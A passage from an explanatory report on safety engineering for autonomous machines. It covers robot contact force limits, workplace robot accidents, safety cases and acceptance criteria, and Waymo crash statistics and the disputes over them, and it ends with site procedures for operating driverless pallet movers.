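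Parma and colleagues include the person's acceleration when predicting how close the person and robot will come if the robot makes a worst-case stop. Their controller then alters the planned movement to keep that distance safe, much like the filter that prevents collisions in the Robotarium. They compared two versions with a standard industrial monitor, both in simulation and on a UR10e industrial arm. The second version adjusted the robot's speed and deviated from the planned path 63% less on average than the first, which made excessive evasive movements. But acceleration is hard to measure cleanly, and a person who is slowing down can change their mind, so a system that relies on it needs a cautious margin for error.

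### Limiting the force of a contact

In some jobs, a worker and a robot are too close to keep a protective distance, such as when both fit parts to the same engine. Power and force limiting allows them to touch but keeps the force and pressure of contact below set limits.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 depend on whether the robot hits a body part briefly or clamps it. In a brief impact, called transient contact, the arm hits a hand and the hand moves away. In clamping, called quasi-static contact, the robot keeps pressing the hand against a table or machine. ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact of less than half a second as brief and generally allows twice as much force as for clamping. It allows no increase for the face, skull or forehead.

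Designers have to limit a robot's speed before it touches anyone, because they cannot rely on the robot detecting contact and stopping. Many robots do detect contact, for example from a change in motor current, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that such methods mostly reduce the force of the clamping phase, which comes after the first peak in force.

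Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the soft tissue between them is a spring. Suppose a 3-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second hits a 1-kilogram body part at rest:

1. Before the impact, the robot has ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 joules of kinetic energy.
2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 metres per second.
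3. At that moment the two masses together have ½ × 4 × 0.75² = 1.125 joules.
4. The missing 0.375 joules are in the compressed tissue, where the force is now at its highest.

The energy in the tissue always equals ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of approach and *μ* is the reduced mass, the product of the two masses divided by their sum. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

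*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the colliding masses stick together and that the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need this assumption. The force peaks at maximum compression, so whether the masses bounce apart afterwards does not affect the limit.

### The chest and the hand

ISO/TS 15066 sets the same force limits for the chest and the hand, 140 newtons for clamping and 280 for a brief impact. It gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand 0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre. Zanella and colleagues use a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms by the specification's method.

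For a hand that is free to move, the reduced mass is 5.545 × 0.6 ÷ 6.145 = 0.54 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 metres per second. For the chest, the reduced mass is 4.87 kilograms and the limit is 0.80 metres per second. The limit is higher for the hand, although the hand is stiffer than the chest, because the hand is light and the robot can push it aside.

In the model, stopping the arm after contact comes too late, because the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after the arm touches the free hand and about 22 milliseconds after it touches the chest.

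A clamped hand cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues treat it as infinitely heavy. This makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the body part's mass unchanged in the formula. The two methods differ much more for the hand than for the chest.

| Highest speed before contact | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move, brief impact | 0.80 m/s | 1.39 m/s |
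| Clamped, using the specification's masses | 0.40 m/s | 0.69 m/s |
| Clamped, treating the body part as immovable | 0.38 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

In this model, an arm that hits a clamped hand at 0.69 metres per second produces about 450 newtons, more than three times the limit. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification's approach may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, arms and hands. This criticism is serious because the hand is the body part workers most often put between a robot and a table. An integrator can use the stricter calculation, measure the force where clamping could happen, or leave enough space there for a hand to escape.

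The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification estimates it by adding the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, but the true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. The estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary, but in some poses it is too low, which makes the limit unsafe.

The body part at risk affects the safe speed even more. If a robot cannot detect which part of a person it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm would then be limited to about 0.15 metres per second for a brief impact and 0.10 if clamping is possible. At 0.10 metres per second, moving a workpiece 60 centimetres takes six seconds. With better information about the person and the surroundings, the arm could often move more than ten times as fast.

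Most force-limiting systems assume that contact is always possible, so they slow the robot even when everybody is far away. *A General Safety Framework* describes designs that lose less time by monitoring distance while people are far off and switching to force limits when somebody comes close. The robot must finish slowing down before the person arrives, so the sensor's reaction time still matters.

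### How researchers measured the pain limits

The contact limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study completed in 2014. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person first felt pain. The probe had a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges. The standard uses the onset of pain as its limit because pain normally begins well before injury. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve a similar study of the injury threshold.

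The choice is cautious, but the study has several gaps. It tested slow pressing, not impacts, so the doubled limit for brief contact is based on other experiments and biomechanical evidence. Its volunteers were healthy, while a factory may employ people with arthritis, fragile skin or an old fracture. People also begin to feel pain at different levels of force, and a single limit for each body part does not reflect this variation. ISO/TS 15066 states that its data are limited and that further research may change the values, but the 2025 edition kept them.

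Another difficulty, which Zanella and colleagues point out, is that the published force limits assume a contact area of no more than 1 square centimetre. If pressure is the limiting factor, doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. A padded arm may therefore be safer than the table indicates, but a narrow tool can exceed the pressure limit long before it reaches the force limit.

*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) argues that the fixed contact area and the refusal to accept any pain leave too little flexibility in assessing risk. The researchers tested directly for injury, using the front paws of pigs as substitutes for human hands. They struck the paws with wedges, edges and sheet-shaped objects at three speeds, with five robot masses and two masses for the human arm. The paws were free to move, and the tests included glancing blows that shear the skin. The results give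 initial energy limits for different shapes, which could help an integrator whose robot handles sheet metal. They cannot show when a person would feel pain, and pig skin may not tear exactly as human skin does.

Energy limits also do not account for what touches the worker. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle is likely to pierce the skin. Zanella and colleagues therefore consider energy useful for controlling a robot but an incomplete measure of harm. They also note that the standards contain little about prolonged contact. A worker who guides a heavy part together with a robot all day might strain a shoulder even if no contact exceeds its limit.

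Even a correct force limit protects people only if the installed robot stays below it everywhere. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports clamping tests with a certified measuring device. The force averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, against a limit of 140. The researchers had put foam on the device and estimated that the force without the foam would be about 117 newtons, with a spread of 53.

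The average is well within the limit, but the spread is large. If the spread is a standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about a third of the contacts would exceed 140 newtons. The paper recommends more precise measurements at every point of a real task where clamping could occur. That is good advice, because the force at the point where a worker's hand gets trapped may be higher than the average.

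Measuring at every point takes time and special equipment. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and suggest that simulation could help integrators choose which points to test. They also expect distance monitoring or ordinary separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications. A fence is often cheaper than proving that every possible contact stays within safe limits.

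### Recorded injuries and deaths

Injury records don't match the pattern that the contact formulas describe. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne searched a national register of workplace deaths for robot-related keywords and found 41 cases in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78% of the cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these deaths happened during maintenance on the robot.

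Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers submitted to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

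Both counts are probably too low. A keyword search misses reports that call the robot a "machine". The severe injury reports cover only amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions, so a cobot that bruises a worker every week would not appear in them. They also leave out states that run their own safety programmes. Neither study could calculate a rate, because nobody records how many hours people spend near robots. The figures therefore cannot show whether working beside an uncaged robot is safer or more dangerous than working near a caged one.

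Safety depends on what happens when people go inside the safeguards. In June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. According to the US Department of Labor, a 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her.

In November 2023 a robot that lifted boxes of peppers at a packing plant in South Korea killed a technician who was checking its sensor. It gripped him and pushed him against the conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

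A protective distance would have helped little in either case, because the work required someone to be within the robot's reach. Force limits could not have made contact with such strong robots gentle. The reliable protection is to isolate the robot's energy supply before anyone enters, which depends on training and daily routine. Designers can help by making faults easy to clear from outside and by preventing a restart until someone has checked that the station is empty.

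### Robots whose next movement is hard to predict

A conventional robot repeats a programmed path, so after a few days beside it, a worker knows where the arm will go next and keeps their hands out of the way without thinking. No formula includes this habit as a safeguard, but it probably prevents many contacts.

A robot controlled by a learned model selects its movements based on what its cameras show. If a box is slightly out of place, the arm may approach from the other side. Some models also select at random between several suitable movements, so the arm can move differently in situations that look identical. A software update may suddenly change how the arm moves, which could put a worker who relied on its old movements in more danger than a newcomer.

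An integrator who knows the arm's path can show that it stays below shoulder height and passes no surface where it could trap a hand. Without a fixed path, the integrator may have to assume that the arm could hit a face or clamp somebody anywhere within its reach. That assumption limits the Franka arm to about 0.10 metres per second. The integrator can recover much of the speed by enforcing boundaries outside the learned model, such as a maximum height or a forbidden zone around the edge of a table.

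A monitor independent of the learned controller can enforce both the distance and force limits, as in runtime assurance. Zanella and colleagues discuss another method, the virtual energy tank, which gives the controller a fixed energy budget. In one experiment they cite, a robot that learned by trial and error completed its task within such a budget, so the cap could apply during training as well as in use. If the budget is very large, however, the robot could still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time.

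A filter that alters a robot's commands can make the robot safer but also harder to anticipate. In the 2026 tests by Parma and colleagues, the first version of the controller kept the robot's distance from people partly by swerving. A worker who sees an arm swerve may step the wrong way or pull back into something else. The second version mostly slowed the robot along its planned path, which seems better for people nearby as well as for production. However, the tests measured deviation from the path, and a small deviation helps a worker only if the worker already knew the path.

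Robots can also move in ways that reveal where they are going. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found that people working with a robot arm coordinated better with it when it exaggerated its path early on to make its goal obvious, for instance by curving towards the left-hand cup well before it had to. A learned model could be trained to move a robot this way, though the paths would be slightly longer. The worker would gain some time to react, but at 30 centimetres this would be too little to replace a limit on speed or force.

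## Showing that the system is safe enough

Protective distances, independent monitors and planned fallbacks each deal with part of the risk. Before releasing a system, its developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers usually do this by writing a safety case, which new UN rules for driverless cars require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

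### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. "The robot is safe" is too vague for any test to support directly, so developers break it into smaller claims that a test or an analysis can support or refute. For the warehouse robot, one branch of the case might look like this:

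- **Claim:** The robot stops before it reaches a person in its path.
- **Evidence:** It stopped in all 500 test runs with a dummy in the aisle.
- **Argument:** The tests covered the speeds, floors and people that the robot will meet, so the result should hold in the warehouse.

The argument is often the weakest of the three. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. Some defeaters undercut the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, all 500 runs may have taken place on a dry floor. Others rebut the claim itself, as when the robot hits a kneeling dummy in a later trial. The developers then have to test more, change the design or narrow the claim. They can also ask someone to write a counter-case that tries to refute the original. This is useful because the people who write a safety case usually want to release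 the product.

The model argument in SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This claim is supported by two others, that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains so outside that context.

To support the claim about the inside, the developers show that their safety requirements would prevent the hazardous scenarios they identified, and that the robot as built meets those requirements. They also have to argue that the list of scenarios is good enough, although they cannot prove it complete.

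The claim about operation outside the defined conditions covers both accidental departures, such as a robot rolling onto a flooded floor, and planned ones, such as a technician driving the robot to the workshop by hand. A developer who tested only the autonomous functions would have no evidence that the trip to the workshop is safe.

### Four standards for "safe enough"

SACE leaves the meaning of "sufficiently safe" open, partly because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job. Developers and regulators use several criteria, and the same system can be safe enough by one but not by another.

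**Absence of unreasonable risk** is the criterion in the car industry's main standards. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. According to Koopman and Widen, engineers usually apply this to one hazard at a time, and the standard does not explicitly require them to add up the hazards. But if a car has 200 unrelated hazards that each cause one serious injury per 100 million miles, together they cause one every 500,000 miles. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks, but it lets the developer define the acceptable total in its own safety case.

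Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses **a careful and competent driver** as its benchmark. This excludes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so the benchmark is harder to meet than one based on the average driver. It is also difficult to apply, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

**Positive risk balance** requires only that the system cause less harm overall than a human driver, normally an average one. Koopman and Widen note that Waymo and Cruise both relied mainly on this criterion to promote their safety.

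**As low as reasonably practicable** is a British legal test, which the rail regulator applied to the Docklands trains. A company must take each further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a fleet injures 60 people in a year, where average drivers would have injured 100 and careful ones 70. Ten of the 60 people are injured because the cars drive past stopped school buses, which a cheap software change would prevent.

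| Criterion | Would it permit this fleet? |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes, because 60 is less than 100 |
| Careful and competent driver | Yes on the total, but no if it applies to each situation, since a careful driver stops for a school bus |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably not, because few people would accept a repeated danger to schoolchildren |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not until the company makes the change |

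US regulators' approach is closer to the third row than the first. To identify a safety defect, NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design fault behind a pattern of harm, and it has not historically weighed this against the vehicle's overall balance of risk.

Koopman and Widen's other objection is that an average can improve while some people become less safe. If robotaxis cut a city's injuries from 100 a year to 60, but injuries in one small district rise from 5 to 10, the balance is positive but the district is worse off. Their example is the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged part of San Francisco. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of interference by robotaxis, 11 of them in the Tenderloin. The district also has unusually many emergency calls, so the cars may have behaved no worse there than elsewhere. But its residents bore more of the risk, and the companies had chosen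 to test there.

The balance can also depend on what people would otherwise have used. Buses and trains are much safer than cars, so a robotaxi that is only as safe as a human driver could increase deaths if it attracts passengers from buses and trains.

### How many miles without a death

Any comparison with human drivers needs enough driving to rule out luck. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

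*m* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 150 miles a day would need five years to cover that distance. It would need ten years to show that its rate was below half the average. Each death would increase the miles required, even if the fleet really is safer.

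| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The calculation assumes that the same system drives all the miles, which may not be true after a software change. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new driving model every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would only show that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the average.

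Waymo's school bus violations show why a software change needs fresh evidence of safety. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. It had finished installing the corrected software in November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents happened after the fix was installed, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. These violations would barely affect an average crash rate, because a car that passes a school bus seldom hits anyone.

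Waymo nevertheless pools all its software versions when it calculates crash rates. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and points to studies of automatic emergency braking that pooled data from several manufacturers. It relies on separate tests before each release to show that the new version is safe. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the safety of the service to date. But the old miles are evidence about the next version only to the extent that the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A new passenger display should make no difference, but a new network for recognising pedestrians might make a large one.

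Aircraft manufacturers cannot test-fly a system for long enough to show directly that it is safe enough. The target in certification rules for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Manufacturers would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to complete those hours, and manufacturers might have to start again after a design change.

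Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts, which they can test, and from evidence that the parts fail independently. A shared cause of failure, such as fog that blinds two obstacle detectors at once, can make the true rate far higher than the calculated one. The method is harder to apply to a neural network, because engineers cannot list the ways it might fail as they can for a pump.

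### What the crash records show

Waymo has the largest record of driverless operation. Its published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was to blame.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
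|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small count, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

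The pattern across crash types is plausible too. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where a cautious driver can avoid most crashes. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do little to prevent. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Companies have to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people often don't report their crashes at all, so the researchers looked for company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. They started with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened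 off public roads, without the automation engaged, or without a real crash, such as when a parking barrier touched a car. All three researchers then judged the remaining 736, and at least two had to agree. They found that 159 crashes passed or might have passed this test.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75% lower). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Estimates for narrower categories are much less certain. The rate for crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

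### Fatal crashes

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safe enough. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. The Waymo was empty in all three, and none was judged to be its fault. In San Francisco, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo stopped in traffic. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit one that was slowing to turn. In Dallas, an SUV struck a pedestrian, who was thrown into the side of a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo told CBS News that its car had detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

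The Dallas crash came after June 2026, so the 271.3 million miles include two fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile calculation assumes no fatal crashes, so it no longer applies, even though the distance is close to that figure.

The IIHS data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every driver involved instead of every death. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If six is the true average, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The cities and years do not match exactly, so the comparison is only suggestive. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

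The IIHS study recorded no deaths over 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

### Disputes over the comparison

Some critics think even the broader question is unsettled. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) added that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis prove less dangerous. Most of the specific criticisms concern how researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers.

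**The choice of baseline.** The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but say that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Newer cars also crash less than older ones. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

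A taxi company might more fairly be compared with taxi drivers. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported that New York researchers claimed Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles. City Journal replied in an opinion article that the claim compared three Waymo crashes with 16 in New York, and that the 95% intervals overlapped. The city's figures also contained 15 fatal crashes and 16 crashes with death or serious injury. That would mean taxis almost never seriously injure anyone without killing somebody, so the city's definition of a serious injury was probably much narrower than the one used for Waymo.

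The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. That comparison makes sense because robotaxis would replace those drivers.

Geography can matter even more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues add no allowance and include the wider urban area, such as Oakland. The benchmarks differ by a factor of five, yet the estimated reductions are 90% and about 76%, partly because the two studies also count Waymo's crashes differently. The finding that Waymo's cars have a lower injury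 crash rate is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

**Under-reporting.** Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by assuming that the police never hear about 32% of these crashes, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this correction, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The correction does not affect the figures for airbags and serious injuries. Sceptics quoted in Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) point out that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report incidents and that NHTSA can investigate discrepancies. Cruise had the same obligation when it left the dragging out of its reports, but hiding enough injury crashes to change Waymo's result would be much harder than omitting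 a detail of one crash.

Waymo's figures are not fully independent, because its own staff helped develop the methods behind them. Journals have reviewed those methods, and the company publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The IIHS researchers chose their own method, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on companies' descriptions of the crashes, some heavily redacted. An independent audit of the mileage would remove much of this reliance.

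Waymo's cars drive in milder conditions than many human drivers do. Its cities have little snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less likely. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location, which accounts for some of this difference, but not for the time of day. Adjusting for that might improve Waymo's results, since crash rates are higher late at night.

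In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars also had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the suspicion that empty seats explain the result. The replies on snow and fast roads are weaker, because the cars have barely driven in those conditions and no adjustment can make up for the missing evidence.

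The data support a fairly strong claim that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the kinds of streets they have served. A safety case for a snowy city or a new generation of software needs further evidence.

### Fleets without a published mileage

Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the distance they drive. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 18 crashes in California in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times. That would be 18 crashes per million miles if its cars had driven 1 million miles, but 1.8 if they had driven 10 million. The IIHS team counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report, but could not tell whether the rate was high or low.

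Raw crash counts can also mislead for Waymo. Its crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew, but its overall crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop may be because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require reports of mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driving with and without a human supervisor. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, and the industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that legislation had stalled in Congress. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Factory robots have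 no equivalent of mileage data.

### Scenario tests, near misses and simulation

Crash statistics are available only after release, so a developer needs other evidence to justify releasing the system. Scenario tests put the system in a chosen situation and check what it does. On a test track, a car can make a hundred approaches to a school bus with flashing lights, in rain, at dusk and with a parked lorry blocking the view. These tests show behaviour that an average crash rate hides, but only in the versions of the situation that somebody thought to set up.

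Developers can detect a change sooner from near misses than from crashes because near misses are more common. Suppose a fleet has one hard-braking conflict every 10,000 miles. In a million miles it has about 100, so a new version that has 50 is very probably different. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same distance would probably contain none or one. Aviation researchers count near mid-air collisions for the same reason. But the new version may have fewer conflicts that are more severe, so developers have to check that the number of conflicts still predicts injuries.

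Simulation allows many more variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also tests the software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This comparison comes closer to the careful and competent standard than crash statistics do.

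Developers need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads to turn simulated crashes into a crash rate. Suppose 20 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins by other cars end in a collision. If developers assume one cut-in every 5,000 miles, they will estimate 0.4 collisions per million miles. If cut-ins actually happen every 1,000 miles, the estimate should be 2, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

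### Checking the simulator

Engineers also need evidence that the simulator is accurate. They first check that the program solves its equations correctly, for instance by seeing whether smaller time steps change the answer. They then compare the simulated brakes, tyres and sensors with measurements from real ones. For the whole system, the most convincing check is to use the simulator to predict the result of a physical test before running the test. The scripted flights for ACAS Xa served a similar purpose.

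The simulator should reproduce the system's failures as well as its successes. Simulated camera images are often too clean, so a network may recognise a pedestrian in them that it would miss through a dirty lens. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so they tested its braking system's decisions but not the system's ability to detect the pedestrian.

Simulated people are another source of error. If developers replay recorded traffic with new software that brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will repeat its original movements and may hit the test car, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Giving the simulated driver reactions solves this problem, but developers must then show that those reactions are realistic.

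It may also not be enough for a simulator to match real tests on average. Suppose it predicts that the warehouse robot needs 1.5 metres to brake on a wet floor, but in real tests the robot needs 1.6 metres on average and 1.8 in the worst run. The average error is only about 7%. The robot also travels 0.3 metres before it brakes, so if its sensor detects people at 1.8 metres, it stops just in time in the simulator. In the worst real run it needs 2.1 metres and would hit the person.

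## Running the system safely day to day

Developers finish the safety case before release, but afterwards floors wear, staff leave and software changes. The organisation that runs the system has to notice when the case no longer matches actual conditions and restrict or correct the system before anyone gets hurt. Most industrial sites already have a safety management system (SMS) for their other hazards, so they mainly need to know what to add to it.

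McDermid and Parsons describe a framework called Safety of Deployed Autonomous Systems (SODA), which the University of York was developing in 2023. It produces an "SMS delta", the set of changes a site's existing safety management system (SMS) needs when an autonomous system arrives. A machine usually comes with general manuals and a safety case for the product. The site's safety staff adapt these to its floors, people and radio coverage, and write the results up as procedures in the company's usual format.

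Suppose a warehouse buys six driverless pallet movers that will share the aisles with people collecting orders on foot. McDermid and Parsons discuss five areas of change, which might produce the following documents.

| Area | What the warehouse writes | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Remote and autonomous operation | A protocol for who has control and how to isolate the autonomy | The control room starts a mover that a technician is repairing |
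| Monitoring and analysis | A regular safety performance report and rules for a lost data link | Near misses become more common and nobody notices |
| Upgrades | An update protocol, including how to return to the old version | A mover behaves in a new way around people who expect the old one |
| Skills and staffing | A handbook, training courses and briefings | A worker steps in front of a mover that cannot stop in time |
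| Incidents and accidents | An incident procedure agreed with the manufacturer | A mover restarts during a rescue, or overwrites its records of the accident |

### Bringing the pallet movers into service

The movers first run at night in aisles closed to everyone except the trial team. The safety staff use these runs to map no-go areas, places with poor radio reception, the charging station and the points where movers should gather in an emergency. Next, an operator drives the movers by remote control during a quiet shift. The movers drive themselves only after that, starting in two aisles at reduced speed. McDermid and Parsons note that full safety documentation is unlikely to exist when trials begin, so the early restrictions have to make up for what is not yet known. The warehouse can lift them one at a time as evidence comes in.

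Once the movers work among people, the warehouse needs a rule about who may enter their area. The rule might admit trained staff, who would use marked crossings, and require an escort for visitors and lorry drivers. Only technicians would enter the charging bay. The rule also helps keep the safety case valid. If the engineers tested the movers only with adults, a lorry driver who brings a child along creates a situation the tests did not cover.

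Remote control adds a hazard because the operator and the software can issue conflicting commands. If an operator mistakenly drives a mover towards a parked forklift, the mover's collision avoidance may override the command, which could prevent a collision. But the same function might also block an operator who is trying to push past fallen boxes to clear a fire exit. The operator may be able to override some functions but not others. The protocol therefore has to state who or what has control at any moment (the control room, a person with a hand-held controller or the software) and require operators to check the mover's surroundings before sending a command.

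### Isolating the autonomy

Before anyone cleans a mover, repairs it or reaches underneath, they have to make sure that it can't start by itself. The warehouse might use this procedure:

1. The technician switches off the autonomous functions with the hand-held controller, and the mover sends back a confirmation.
2. The technician lowers the forks, switches off the drive power at the vehicle and fits a personal padlock to the switch.
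3. The control room sends a command to move, and the technician checks from a safe distance that nothing happens.
4. After the work, the same technician removes the padlock, steps clear and tells the control room that the mover can return to service.

The confirmation in the first step is not enough because it comes from electronics that may be faulty. The padlock also keeps the control room from restarting the mover by mistake, which matters if one control room looks after several sites.

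Rescuers need the same protection but can't learn the procedure while somebody is trapped. McDermid and Parsons want emergency crews to have independent verification of the isolation. The warehouse could put the switch on the outside of every mover and train someone on each shift to lock it. After the 2023 Cruise crash, responders had to ask the company's remote staff to keep the car in place, which works only if the staff answer.

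### When the data link drops

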